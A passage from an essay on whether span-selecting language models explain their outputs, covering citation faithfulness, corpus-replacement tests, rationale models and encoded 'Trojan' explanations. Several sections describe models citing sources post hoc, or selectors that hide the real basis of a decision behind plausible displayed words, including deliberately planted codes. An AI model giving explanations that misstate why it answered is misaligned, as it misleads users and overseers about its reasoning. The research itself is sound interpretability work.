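The appended words had no factual context, so they gave the model no new reason to cite the document. Wallat and colleagues therefore treated a citation of the altered document as a sign that the model was matching words. The new answer repeated the original statement in 63–70% of cases. In those cases, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time (116 of 936) when it was a random one, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but hadn't cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

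These figures measure how often the model cited documents that the researchers had altered to attract a citation. They are high enough to cast doubt on the citations, but they don't mean that 57% of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful, though the paper's abstract might suggest this. The model could have taken its answer from the original passage and then cited the altered document as well. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the added text didn't change how the model produced its answer, and they tested only one model.

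A model that copies a particular occurrence can't post-rationalise in this way. CoG selects a phrase by selecting its location, so it has no later step at which it could attach a more convincing source. Whether this holds for every displayed span depends on whether anything else contributed to the output.

But copying doesn't guarantee a good citation. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document was retrieved, had a causal effect on the statement and supports it. By this definition, the Saint Demetrius passage would fail as a citation for the church's location, because it supplied the word but not the fact. A post-rationalised citation has the opposite fault, since it can support the statement without having had any effect on it.

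Copying links text to its source more reliably than an ordinary model's citations or quotations do. *GenProve* (2026) trains a model to produce provenance tags along with its answer. In its error analysis, some well-formed tags point to sentences without the relevant evidence, and some supported sentences have no tag.

Models can also make mistakes when they quote. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked models to reproduce passages exactly from contracts, scientific articles and code. Even with the passage in their input, the models sometimes replaced a word with a plausible alternative or continued past the end of the passage. The main experiments used fairly small models, with 4 to 8 billion weights, and larger ones may copy more reliably. But an ordinary model still predicts each token of a quotation, and any of those predictions can be wrong.

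### Finding a match after the fact

A search for matching text can produce a display that looks just like a copied span with its source. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) compares a response from OLMo, an open language model, with all 4.6 trillion tokens of the model's training data. Its index sorts every position in the data alphabetically by the text that begins there. This puts identical strings next to each other, so the tool can find the longest match for any part of the response with a single lookup.

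The tool then keeps the matches least likely to occur by chance, which it estimates by multiplying the frequencies of their tokens. For a response of 450 tokens, it keeps 23 matches. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match and ranks them with BM25, a standard formula that scores two texts by the words they share, giving rare words more weight. The whole process takes about four and a half seconds. In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the tool highlighted those words and displayed a web page that contained them.

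The page can help a user check a fact, but OLMo didn't retrieve it when it wrote the sentence. Liu and colleagues caution that the documents "should not be interpreted as having a causal effect" on the output, or as evidence for the output. The tool receives only the text of the prompt and the response, so it would have returned the same documents if a person had written the same sentence about the Space Needle in reply to the same prompt.

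When a model selects spans, the link between its words and their source is part of how it produced those words. A system that links words to a source in some other way looks the same on screen, because both show highlighted words next to a document. Readers can tell them apart only if they know how the systems were designed.

### Replacing the corpus

The most direct evidence that a span-selecting model depends on its corpus comes from intervening on the corpus, that is, changing it to see whether the output changes. Min and colleagues updated NPM's copy of Wikipedia from 2019 to 2022 and left the encoder unchanged, so any change in the answers came from the corpus.

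They used sentences with a missing fact, such as "Contributor Covenant is developed by ___", and divided them into two sets of 3,000. One set covered facts that were new or had changed, and the other covered facts that had stayed the same. For comparison, they ran the same test on T5, an ordinary model that generates its answers, with and without Wikipedia passages in its prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the 2019 result before the arrow and the 2022 result after it.

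| Model | Unchanged facts | Changed facts |
|---|---|---|
| NPM | 18.9 → 19.5 | 2.9 → 17.5 |
| T5 with retrieved passages | 13.7 → 14.9 | 3.0 → 20.1 |
| T5 alone | 1.9 | 0.4 |

The unchanged facts serve as a control. NPM's accuracy on them hardly moved, so the new corpus didn't simply make every question easier. On the changed facts, accuracy rose by 14.6 percentage points, or about 440 more correct answers. The number of answers that changed was probably higher, because switching from one wrong answer to another doesn't affect accuracy.

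This sensitivity isn't special to span selection. In the same table, T5 with retrieved passages gained even more, 17.1 points, although it composed its answers from a fixed vocabulary. If sensitivity to a new corpus were enough to make a source a faithful explanation, the passages in T5's prompt would qualify too, and advocates of span selection usually want to claim more for their models than that.

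The effect of an edit can also be hard to predict. Cao and colleagues tripled their phrase index without retraining the model. Accuracy rose from 34.27% to 39.59% on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, but fell from 28.27% to 27.14% on ARC-Challenge, which contains difficult school science questions. The corpus clearly mattered in both cases, but knowing which phrases had been added would not have been enough to predict which score would rise.

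Replacing a whole corpus also doesn't reveal much about any single source. Suppose NPM completes the sentence about Contributor Covenant correctly with the 2022 corpus and displays one passage. The new corpus might contain several passages that name the same developer, and NPM might give the same answer without the one it displayed. The 2022 corpus also had 48 million more tokens than the old one, so the replacement changed the competing spans as well as the correct one.

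In these tests, a word-matching filter called BM25 first narrowed the corpus to three passages per question, and NPM's encoder searched only those. If an answer changed, BM25 could have selected different passages, the encoder could have ranked the spans in them differently, or both. To find out whether one passage mattered, a researcher would have to change only that passage.

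## Is the displayed span all that produced the output?

Changing a single passage gives a clear result only if the answer depended on that passage. The case for self-explanation assumes that one span supplied the output and nothing else contributed. No published system fully meets this description. Some combine many spans into one answer, and others use filters, word lists, random draws or an ordinary vocabulary.

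### One answer from several occurrences

NPM chooses the string with the highest total score across its occurrences, so the winning string may not be the one with the best single match. Suppose that a query asks for a city, and that the search finds five spans with these invented scores:

| String | Score of each occurrence | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Lyon | 11 | 11 |
| Paris | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 12 |

"Paris" wins by 12 to 11, although the closest span in the corpus is "Lyon". Deleting any one of the four occurrences of "Paris" lowers its total to 9 and changes the answer to "Lyon", so the answer depended equally on all four. A display could truthfully call one of them a source, but calling it "the" source would hide the other three.

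If there is a fifth occurrence of "Paris", also with a score of 3, the total rises to 15. Deleting any one occurrence leaves 12, which still beats the 11 for "Lyon". Someone who removed the occurrences one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered, yet removing any two would change the answer. No single occurrence is the source, even in the sense that the answer depends on it. An accurate explanation has to describe the occurrences as a group, by saying that any four of the five are enough to beat "Lyon".

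Deletions are harder to interpret when the search keeps only the nearest neighbours. If one of the 4,096 start tokens that NPM retrieves on a classification task is removed from the corpus, the next nearest takes its place. Suppose the search in the first example keeps only five spans, and the sixth is another "Paris" with a score of 2.9. If one of the original four "Paris" spans is deleted, the sixth span replaces it and "Paris" still wins, by 11.9 to 11. The output stays the same even though the deleted span contributed to the original total.

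Whether one close match outweighs several loose ones also depends on how the similarities are scaled. Each score is the exponential of a similarity, and on classification tasks Min and colleagues divide the similarity by 5 first. In the example, this would reduce the score of "Lyon" from 11 to about 1.6 and each score for "Paris" from 3 to about 1.2, so two occurrences of "Paris" would be enough to outweigh "Lyon".

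Other systems pool occurrences too. *CoCoLex* adds up the similarities of all context positions that hold the same token. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023), a study of kNN-LM, notes that many of the 1,024 neighbours retrieved at each step share the same next token.

NEST chooses a token by adding up the retrieval probabilities of its occurrences and mixing the total with an ordinary model's prediction. It then copies the words that follow from the single occurrence with the highest retrieval probability. The reader sees only that occurrence's source, although the others also contributed to the choice of token. To avoid repetition, NEST blocks any stretch of text it has already copied, so a source shown late in an answer may be the second-best match.

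### Filters before the scorer

NPM's accuracy on LAMA T-REx, a set of fill-in-the-blank facts, fell from 34.5% to 16.1% without the BM25 filter, which limited the encoder to three passages per question. So more than half of the score depended on a step that the displayed passage doesn't show. A passage was displayed only if it shared enough words with the query to pass the filter and then scored well with the encoder.

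Min and colleagues suggest two reasons for the drop. Word matching and learned vectors may pick up different kinds of relevance, and a search of only three passages can compare every vector exactly instead of approximately. Removing the filter changed both at once, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

CoG filters documents with a separate neural network called DPR, which picks the 1,024 that best match the topic of the prefix before CoG scores any phrases. In tests on Wikipedia text, these documents contained about 950,000 candidate phrases on average. Lan and colleagues also tried a larger collection of more than 4.8 million documents, from which DPR kept about one in 4,700. Phrases in the rest could not be selected, however well they fit. The newer FoSS uses the same filter with the same cutoff. Unlike BM25, which is a formula anyone can read, DPR chooses documents using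 its own trained weights.

Cao and colleagues don't use a document search, but they still filter the candidates by leaving very common phrases out of their index. They calculated that the most frequent 1% of phrases in Wikipedia accounted for half of all the entries. Leaving these phrases out makes the search practical, but some spans in the documents can then never be the answer.

### Search errors

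Comparing a query with every vector in a large corpus is slow, so most systems use an approximate index, which can miss the closest match. These errors affect the output, and sometimes they improve it. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* compared approximate and exact search in kNN-LM. The table gives the perplexity, for which lower is better:

| Retrieval | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary language model) | 21.75 |
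| Approximate neighbours, approximate distances | 19.17 |
| Approximate neighbours, exact distances | 19.67 |
| Exact neighbours, exact distances | 19.74 |

Making the search exact reduced kNN-LM's advantage over the ordinary model by about a fifth. Part of this loss came from an untuned setting, but exact neighbours still did slightly worse after tuning. The paper's tentative explanation is that the datastore held the same text the language model was trained on, so exact matches encouraged overfitting and a little imprecision helped. That explanation may not apply to a model that retrieves from a new corpus, and Min and colleagues suspected that exact search had helped NPM.

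The display can't show matches that the index missed, so a reader might assume that the top result is the best match in the corpus when it is only the best one the search found.

### Labels, random draws and joined phrases

NPM classifies a review by using word lists to match retrieved words, such as "awesome" or "broken", to labels, rather than by copying a label from anywhere. A word on neither list is ignored, even if it is the closest match. Editing the lists could therefore change the label even if the corpus and encoder stayed the same. Min and colleagues took their lists from earlier work on kNN-LM.

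CoG does copy its phrases, but one of its two settings chooses them partly at random. The first setting always takes the highest-scoring candidate. The second, nucleus sampling, keeps the most probable candidates until their probabilities add up to 95%, then draws one at random. CoG doesn't pool occurrences of the same phrase, so the five spans in the example above would be five separate candidates. The first setting would choose "Lyon". Nucleus sampling would choose "Lyon" 48% of the time (11 in 23) and one of the occurrences of "Paris" 52% of the time, so chance would partly determine which passage was displayed.

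The random setting is useful because CoG repeats itself without it. Lan and colleagues measured a diversity score of 89.07 with sampling and 43.03 without. The score falls when a text reuses the same runs of words.

Each copied phrase also becomes part of the prefix used to choose the next one, and the joined text can make a claim that appears in none of its sources. In one of Lan and colleagues' examples, CoG copied a wind speed of "106 km/h" and then copied "75 mph" from a document about winds of "at least 120 km/h (75 mph)". Both phrases have real sources, but 106 km/h is about 66 mph, and the sources don't explain why CoG mistakenly put the two numbers together.

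### Adding up the ways to build an answer

On multiple-choice tests, Cao and colleagues score each option by adding up the probabilities of all the ways to build it. Their example "Flag burning sends a powerful message" has six words, so it can be divided in up to 32 ways. Liu and colleagues found that simply adding phrases to a model's vocabulary doesn't work, because the ambiguity about how to divide a text prevents the model from learning properly.

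To calculate the total, let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the tokens of an option, and let $A_j$ be the total probability of every way of building the first $j$ of them, with $A_0 = 1$. Then

$$A_j = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} A_i \; p(x_{i+1:j} \mid x_{1:i})$$

Each term covers the divisions whose last piece runs from token $i+1$ to token $j$. Take Cao and colleagues' shorter example, "The moon rises", with invented probabilities:

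| Division | Probability |
|---|---|
| The + moon + rises | 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.001 |
| The moon + rises | 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 |
| The moon rises | 0.002 |
| **Total** | **0.005** |

If the model had retrieved the whole sentence from a document, that document would account for 40% of the total. The rest would come from other phrases and ordinary tokens. For the medical question about the withdrawn 16-year-old, Cao and colleagues don't report what share the retrieved phrase contributed to the correct option, or whether the model would have chosen that option without it.

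Retrieved phrases matter on some tests. When Cao and colleagues switched them off, accuracy on OpenbookQA fell from 36.27% to 23.73%. The number of phrases retrieved at each step matters little. Average accuracy over five benchmarks was 30.62% with only the top phrase and 30.78% with the top 128. A short list of sources may therefore be enough, although an answer option with several words still takes several steps, each with its own top phrase.

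NEST departs further from the premise on these tests, because it scores the options with its mixture of retrieval and ordinary prediction and doesn't copy a span.

### Words from the ordinary vocabulary

CoG, FoSS and the model from Cao and colleagues all keep an ordinary vocabulary for when no phrase fits. Tokens from that vocabulary have no source to display, so the displayed spans can explain at most the rest of the text.

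That share is hard to establish for CoG. Lan and colleagues report the lengths of its "copied phrases", and single words make up 58.3% of them when CoG always takes the top candidate and 43.4% when it samples. The shares for lengths of one to six add up to 100%, and the figures don't show which words were copied from documents and which were taken from the vocabulary, although the caption suggests that the single words came from documents. CoG's training also labels a piece as a vocabulary token when the matching text is too short, so many of the single words may have no source.

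These percentages count pieces, not words. Weighted by length, single words make up about 32% of the text without sampling and 20% with it. If all of them came from the vocabulary, up to a third of the text would have no source. If the figures cover only pieces copied from documents, they don't show how often CoG used the vocabulary. FoSS avoids this uncertainty because Xue and colleagues allow only spans of two to eight tokens from the corpus, so any token added on its own comes from the fixed vocabulary.

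Cao and colleagues control the balance between phrases and tokens with a threshold. By default, their model discards any phrase with a probability below 0.4, even if it ranks first. They measured the quality of free text at different "token rates", the proportion of ordinary tokens used in generation, using MAUVE, a statistical measure of how closely generated text resembles human writing. Quality peaked at a token rate of about 0.89. A poorly chosen phrase harms the text more than a poorly chosen token, because it is longer and the model has to continue from it.

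If the token rate counts steps, 11 steps in every 100 copy a phrase, and at an average of three tokens per phrase, about 27% of the text would be copied. If it counts tokens of text, only 11% would be copied. Either way, the model wrote best when most of its text had no source to show. Still, Cao and colleagues say that the text was less factual when they removed phrases altogether.

Some newer systems combine copying from the context with ordinary prediction. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes a model that mixes the two with a learned gate. Training rewards only the combined prediction and never labels a token as copied, so the model learns when to copy without being shown. A word that appears in the context can receive probability from both routes, so a match with the context doesn't prove that the model copied it.

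An ordinary model can also decide where a copied span ends. *When Copying Is Hard* proposes CopyGen, in which a verifier checks each proposed span and trims it. In the paper's tests on literature, the median proposal was 197 tokens long and the median accepted span was 140.

In NEST, this check can be made stricter or looser. With Li and colleagues' setting, NEST always accepts a copied token if its probability is at least 5% of the most likely token's. If the most likely token had a probability of 0.6, any copied token with a probability of 0.03 or more would pass. As they loosened the check, the average proposed span grew from 5 tokens to 35. Such a span is a real quotation, but the source doesn't explain why the quotation stops where it does.

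### How training chooses the correct source

To train a model that selects particular occurrences, researchers need a rule for choosing the correct source of each phrase. The documents don't supply one, because whoever wrote "a powerful message" probably didn't copy it from any of the other documents that contain the same words.

For CoG, Lan and colleagues take the longest match found in the 1,024 documents that DPR ranks as most similar, and record its position. For each phrase, Cao and colleagues first use BM25 to find ten candidates among the passages that contain the identical words. An off-the-shelf phrase encoder then picks the candidate whose vector is closest to the original's. In later rounds, the model's own ranking can replace this choice. NPM needs no rule for choosing among identical strings, because its training counts all of those in the batch as correct.

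None of these methods tests whether a source supports the text. They also teach the models little about choosing between identical strings. Cao and colleagues train their model to score the chosen phrase above a set of wrong ones, but they exclude from that set any phrase that matches the start of the true continuation. This avoids penalizing a good answer, but it also excludes other occurrences of the chosen phrase, so training pulls the prefix towards one source without pushing it away from the rest.

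CoG's training treats all the other phrases in the source document as wrong answers. If the correct phrase appears there twice, one copy counts as right and the other as wrong, even when both would serve equally well. NPM's objective adds up a blank's similarities to all the correct occurrences, so the blank can score well by being very close to one and far from the others. The objective doesn't specify which one, so the choice can be arbitrary here too.

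This complicates the question of why a model showed one occurrence of a phrase and not another. In Cao and colleagues' model, BM25 and an older encoder first determined what counted as relevant, and the model's own selections then modified that standard. A reader may take the displayed passage as the one the model ranked as most relevant, but a full answer would have to include these choices, which took place before anyone asked the question.

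It is unclear how much the choice of source affects output quality. After the model revised its own targets in two rounds, its MAUVE score for free text rose from 7.86 to 81.58, while its accuracy on OpenbookQA hardly changed, from 37.07% to 36.27%. But each revision could change a phrase's length as well as its source, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

FoSS adds randomness to the span lengths used in training. When the procedure finds a matching span, it accepts the span with a fixed probability and otherwise tries a longer one. Xue and colleagues do this so that the model trains on the same sentence divided in several ways.

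### What a system would have to log

To check whether the displayed span was all that produced an output, someone would need a record of everything else that could have contributed:

| Possible contributor | What to log |
|---|---|
| Other occurrences | Every retrieved occurrence of the winning string and of its closest rivals, with scores |
| Filters | The documents or passages that passed the filter, and the rules for leaving phrases out of the index |
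| Approximate search | The index settings, and the result of an exact search for comparison |
| Word lists and thresholds | The lists and values in use at the time |
| Sampling | The probability of each candidate, and the random seed |
| Several ways to build an answer | The probability of each division, and the source of each phrase in it |
| Ordinary vocabulary | The origin of every token, and any mixing weight |
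| Trimming | The full proposed span, and the point where the model cut it |

The log would also need to include the text before each copied span, since that text was the query. The premise would hold only if the log recorded one occurrence, found by an exact search of the whole corpus, with no word list, random draw, vocabulary token or trimming. A multi-word phrase that CoG copies without sampling comes closest, because it has a single source and is chosen on its own score. Even then, DPR has excluded most of the corpus before CoG scores anything.

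## Does an opaque scorer defeat the claim?

Even if the displayed span is all that CoG copied, CoG's trained encoders still ranked it above every other span, and the display doesn't show how. Critics can raise three objections on this basis: very different scorers can produce the same display, ordinary language models also choose from a scored table, and citing a span to explain that same span may be circular.

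### Two scorers that agree once

Suppose only two passages in a corpus name a city. One is "Saint Demetrius is the patron saint of Thessaloniki." The other is "The Parthenon, a temple completed in 432 BC, stands on a hill above Athens." Two scorers rank the cities by dot product, as CoG does, but with different encoders. The topic scorer encodes how much a text concerns saints and how much it concerns ancient temples. The length scorer encodes only how short a passage is, and it gives every query the same vector. The vector values are invented.

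| | Topic scorer | Length scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Vector for "Thessaloniki" | (4, 1) | (4, 0) |
| Vector for "Athens" | (2, 5) | (2, 0) |
| Query: "Hagios Demetrios is located in ___" | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Scores for Thessaloniki and Athens | **12**, 6 | **12**, 6 |
| Query: "The Parthenon is located in ___" | (0, 3) | (3, 0) |
| Scores for Thessaloniki and Athens | 3, **15** | **12**, 6 |

On the first query, the scorers give the same answer, source and scores, so their displays would look identical. On the second, the topic scorer gives "Athens" and the length scorer gives "Thessaloniki" again. Someone who had seen only the first display could not have predicted this.

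A defender can reply that the display is meant to explain one output, not to predict the next. Both scorers copied "Thessaloniki" from the passage about Saint Demetrius, so the display correctly shows where the word came from. Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) set a higher standard in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*. They argue that an explanation should help people understand how a model's outputs depend on its inputs, and that this requires knowing how the explanation itself was produced.

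The objection doesn't depend on that standard, though, because the scorers already differ on the first query. If the passage about Saint Demetrius had been much longer, the length scorer would have produced "Athens", while the topic scorer might still have produced "Thessaloniki". So the reason for "Thessaloniki" rather than "Athens" differs between the two scorers, and the display doesn't show either reason.

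Training would probably eliminate a scorer that uses only length, but a trained scorer can still combine topic with length or position. Researchers have measured such preferences in retrieval encoders. The display doesn't show which of these factors decided a particular case.

### A vocabulary is also a table

Cao and colleagues point out that an ordinary language model also matches a prefix against a table of scored entries. Their model's table holds phrases and single tokens, and they treat the single tokens as "special phrases".

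Selecting the top entry from a scored table is not enough to explain an output, because by that standard every language model's outputs would count as explained. When GPT-2 writes "Paris", it could display the row of its vocabulary that contains "Paris". The display would accurately show where the word came from, but nobody would regard it as an explanation.

The natural reply is that a source, unlike a vocabulary entry, has a context. Cao and colleagues prefer phrases both because readers can trace them and because the surrounding text makes their vectors more distinctive. Phrases are also easier to replace than a vocabulary. When Cao and colleagues swapped their Wikipedia phrases for 3 million from medical texts, without retraining, accuracy rose from 25.69% to 26.38% on Med-USMILE and from 29.44% to 29.50% on MedMCQA, another medical test. These gains amount to about nine questions on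 the first test and two or three on the second, so they are better evidence that the new phrases did no harm than that they helped.

The reply is right that a retrieved span differs from a row in a vocabulary, because the span comes with context that a reader can use to check an answer. Whether that context also helps explain the ranking depends on the model. In *Generation with Dynamic Vocabulary*, the sentence around a phrase doesn't affect the phrase's score, even if a display includes that sentence.

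In the model from Cao and colleagues, context affects the score through a deep network in which any nearby word might have mattered. An ordinary model just looks up each token's vector. Context therefore makes the source more useful to a reader but the scoring harder to follow.

### Explaining a word with the same word

If someone asks why a model wrote "Thessaloniki", the answer "because it retrieved 'Thessaloniki'" seems to repeat what needed explaining. A classifier that labels a film review positive and highlights "a joy from start to finish" avoids this problem, because the highlighted words differ from the label.

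The best reply to the charge of circularity is that the explanation cites a particular occurrence of the word, not just the string. "The model copied this word from the third paragraph of this article" is informative because it would be false of an ordinary model that produced the same word from its weights. The explanation is therefore not circular as an account of where the word came from.

The explanation becomes circular again when someone asks why the model selected that passage. "Because it contains 'Thessaloniki'" presupposes that "Thessaloniki" was already the answer. "Because it ranked first" only restates that the model selected it, since selecting a span means taking the one that ranks first. A better answer would identify a feature of the passage that raised its score, such as the saint's name, and give evidence that it did so.

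### Models that select part of their input

Researchers have had a similar dispute about rationale models, which classify a text after discarding most of it. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks together. A selector picks some words from the input, and a predictor uses only those words to assign a label or rating. For a beer review with five stars for appearance, the selected words might be "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

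Nobody tells the selector which words to choose. Let $z_t$ be 1 if it selects word $t$ and 0 otherwise, and let $f(z, x)$ be the predictor's output for the selected words of the text $x$. Training tries to minimise

$$\lVert f(z, x) - y \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

The first term is the squared error against the true rating $y$. The second penalises long selections, and the third penalises selections broken into many pieces. In tests on beer reviews, 96% of the words selected for appearance came from sentences that people had marked as describing appearance, which measures the plausibility of the selections rather than their faithfulness.

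Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, proposed a simpler method called FRESH:

1. Train a model on complete texts and use its attention weights or gradients to score the importance of each word. (Gradients measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input.)
2. Keep the words with the highest scores, or the run of words with the highest total.
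3. Train a separate classifier on these snippets alone.

"Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction" describes FRESH as faithful by construction because the classifier receives only the snippet. According to the paper, this holds "even if the classifier is arbitrarily complex". The importance scores don't need to be faithful either, since the snippets remain faithful "with respect to" the final classifier. The snippet therefore shows exactly what text that classifier received, but not why the model used for scoring rated those words so highly.

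The broader claim is still common. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) describes the two-part design as "ensuring that the selected words were responsible for the classification". *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) also credits the design with faithful interpretation but warns that such models can select meaningless text.

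Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, call the advantage "certification of exclusion", a guarantee that unselected words contribute nothing to the prediction. The guarantee holds for the predictor's input, but the selector processes the whole text, so an unselected word can still affect the label by changing which words the selector passes on.

### Codes in the selected words

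Zheng and colleagues describe a rationale model that would meet the usual definition of faithfulness but explain nothing. An ordinary classifier first labels the whole sentence. If the label is positive, the selector passes the first word to the predictor, and if it is negative, the first two. The predictor only has to count the words. This model can be as accurate as the classifier inside it. A subtler version passes on the three most positive or most negative words, depending on the label. That selection looks sensible, even though the classifier chose the label before the words were selected.

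Jacovi and Goldberg call this kind of explanation a Trojan explanation, because it carries information in a way a reader wouldn't expect. To test whether trained models could encode their decisions this way, they tried to predict each model's decision from the positions of the selected words alone. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| Dataset | Chance | Model from Lei and colleagues | FRESH |
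|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews, 2 labels) | 50.0 | 69.1 | 54.2 |
| AG News (news topics, 4 labels) | 25.0 | 41.4 | 35.4 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials, 3 labels) | 33.3 | 33.5 | 38.9 |

Positions usually gave some information about the decision. In a second test, Jacovi and Goldberg used only the length of the text and its counts of capital letters and punctuation marks. On AG News, these features predicted the decision of Lei and colleagues' model 46.8% of the time when taken from the selected text, and 41.4% when taken from the full text.

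Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this shows only that the design doesn't prevent the predictors from using such signals, not that they did use them. Position could also be related to the label for innocent reasons, for example if negative reviews tend to begin with the complaint.

Liu and colleagues showed how easily a predictor can use meaningless patterns. They made the selector choose about 10% of the words in beer reviews at random and trained a predictor on those words. It reached about 95% accuracy on the training data. A classifier trained on full reviews scored only about 58% on the same snippets, so the snippets contained little real sentiment. The predictor did much worse on new reviews, which suggests that it had mostly memorised chance patterns in the training data. In one example, which they admit is cherry-picked, the whole rationale for a positive review was a full stop.

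Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a general definition of the problem. Let $x_v = a$ mean that the parts of the input at positions $v$ have the values $a$, and let $E_v = 1$ mean that the explanation selects exactly those positions. An explanation is "encoding" if, for some of the selections it makes,

$$q(y \mid x_v = a,\, E_v = 1) \neq q(y \mid x_v = a)$$

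where $q$ is the probability of the label $y$. In other words, the act of selection carries information that the selected values don't. In their example, a method displays a patient's height when the full record points to pneumonia, and hair colour when it points to a cold. Height reveals nothing about pneumonia, but the fact that the method selected it does. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) had already proved that, when labels contain no noise, a selector can encode the label by selecting at most one feature. Puli and colleagues also found encoding in explanations that language models generated for the sentiment of film reviews.

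In *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) deliberately planted such codes. They used graph networks, which represent an input as points joined by links. Self-explaining versions of these networks also have a selector and a predictor. The researchers added one comma and one full stop to every film review in a dataset, so neither mark could indicate the label, and trained models to offer one of the marks as the explanation. One model still classified 82.6% of reviews correctly, compared with 84.0% for a version trained normally.

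A standard test of sufficiency, which replaces the unselected part of an input with the unselected part of another input, rejected only 7% to 14% of these deliberately planted explanations, depending on the model. A new test from Azzolin and colleagues rejected 49% to 62%. They also found that similar explanations can emerge without being planted.

### Hidden decisions and harmless changes

A selector can mislead without using a code. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review that reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose a model has learned that "Iran" is a more reliable sign of a negative review than "disappointed", and its training rewards selections that people would consider reasonable. The selector could then choose a negative label because of "Iran" but select "disappointed" for display. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change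 the label, but a reader shown only "disappointed" couldn't tell.

In the dominant selector problem, the model predicts, selects evidence and then predicts again, although it appears to select evidence before making any prediction. The example is fictional, so it shows that the problem is possible but doesn't show that it is common.

Zheng and colleagues tested how predictable selectors are. They trained two rationale models on film reviews with five levels of sentiment, then replaced one word at a time with a close synonym, such as "story" with "narrative". Human judges agreed that 91 of 100 sampled replacements left the sentiment unchanged and that the original rationale was still adequate in those 91 cases.

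Among replacements that also left the model's prediction unchanged, the selection changed in 33.5% of cases for one model and 22.6% for the other. In the less stable model, about 70% of the changes affected words other than the one replaced, often five or more words away. In the other, 78% of the changes were at the replaced word itself, which is less surprising.

They also asked graduate students with a background in machine learning to study ten of a model's selections and then identify its real selections on new sentences. The students were right 45 times out of 80. Someone guessing would do at least that well about one time in six.

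These results show that people can't easily predict what a selector will choose. But each selection may still have been exactly what the predictor received, so the results don't show that the displayed words were wrong. The study was small, and the better of the two models labelled only 47.3% of reviews correctly. More accurate selectors might be more stable, although in this study the more accurate model was the less stable one.

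### Where the comparison fails

A span-selecting model has an advantage over rationale models because no second network turns its selected text into a label. If it selects "Thessaloniki", the answer is "Thessaloniki", and the number or position of the words can't secretly mean "Athens". A Trojan explanation needs something to decode it, so it can't arise for a single copied answer.

Running text is slightly different because CoG's prefix encoder processes each copied phrase before the model chooses the next one. An early phrase might therefore influence later ones in ways a reader wouldn't expect, even though every phrase appears in full.

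But FRESH guarantees that the predictor used only the displayed text, and a span-selecting model has no predictor. Its selector produces the answer by itself, using the query and the whole set of candidates, so it is a dominant selector by design.

Puli and colleagues' definition can make this more precise if we extend it to retrieval and treat the span, without the query, as the explanation. The words at a given place in the corpus are the same for every query, so on their own they carry no information about which answer the model will give to this one. The model's selection of the span completely determines the answer, so all the information about the output is in that selection, which the display does not explain.

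Jacovi and Goldberg's remedy doesn't transfer to span-selecting models either. They suggest that a classifier should first decide using the full text, then select a snippet, and finally check that it makes the same decision from the snippet alone. The snippet is then evidence for a decision already made, so it can't have caused that decision. (Zheng and colleagues object that the classifier may behave arbitrarily on text with missing words.) A span-selecting model decides by selecting the span, so there is no earlier decision for the span to support.

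Prototype models are a closer match. In *This Reads Like That*, Fanconi, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2023) built a classifier that compares a new film review with a small set of typical ones from its training data and can show the most similar one as the reason for its label. They concede that their model still relies on "a black box encoder". They didn't think showing the matching review was enough, so they added a procedure that removes words one at a time to find which ones the similarity depends on.

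### How much a partial explanation can do

Defenders of span selection can accept all of this and reply that explanations are usually partial. They can cite Lipton's point that a cause can explain an event even if nobody can explain the cause. For example, a sick classmate can explain a child's measles even if nobody knows how the classmate caught it.

The reply works for some purposes. Jacovi and Goldberg list three reasons someone might want an explanation: to dispute a decision, debug a model, and judge whether to trust its advice. A retrieved source helps with each. A user can object that the source is out of date, a developer can find and correct a false sentence in the corpus, and someone unsure about an answer can read the passage it came from.

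A retrieved span is a limited explanation when the complaint is about why the model chose it. Suppose a developer finds that a model keeps copying from one unreliable website although better sources are available. The displayed spans show this pattern, but they don't show whether the encoder is responding to the site's wording, its short pages or the names it mentions. If the developer deletes the site, the model might start copying from another with the same features. A partial explanation can leave out background details and still be an explanation, but this one leaves out whatever distinguished the selected span from its rivals.

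Defenders can also point out that every explanation stops somewhere. Explaining the ranking would raise questions about the encoder's weights, then about its training data, and so on. They might therefore ask why an explanation shouldn't stop at the source.

How far an explanation must go depends on the question. Identifying the source is enough to explain where a word came from. Explaining the choice between two cities also requires identifying a difference between the passages that changed their scores, but not the history of the encoder's training. If the scorer only counted matching words, a reader could find that difference by recalculating the scores.

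Zheng and colleagues ask a similar question about rationale models. Supporters of these models already accept that the predictor can be a black box, so if the selector is also a black box, "exactly what about the model is interpretable?" In a span-selecting model, the copying step is interpretable, because anyone can check it by comparing the output with the source. But the model would copy any top-ranked span in the same way, so the copying can't explain why the model chose this one.

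## What does a retrieved source reveal about why it was chosen?

A reader who sees a copied span beside its source can safely infer that the span was in the reference corpus, passed any filters, and got a high score from the encoder. Its score may not have been the highest in the corpus, because approximate search can miss spans and random sampling can pick a lower-scoring one.

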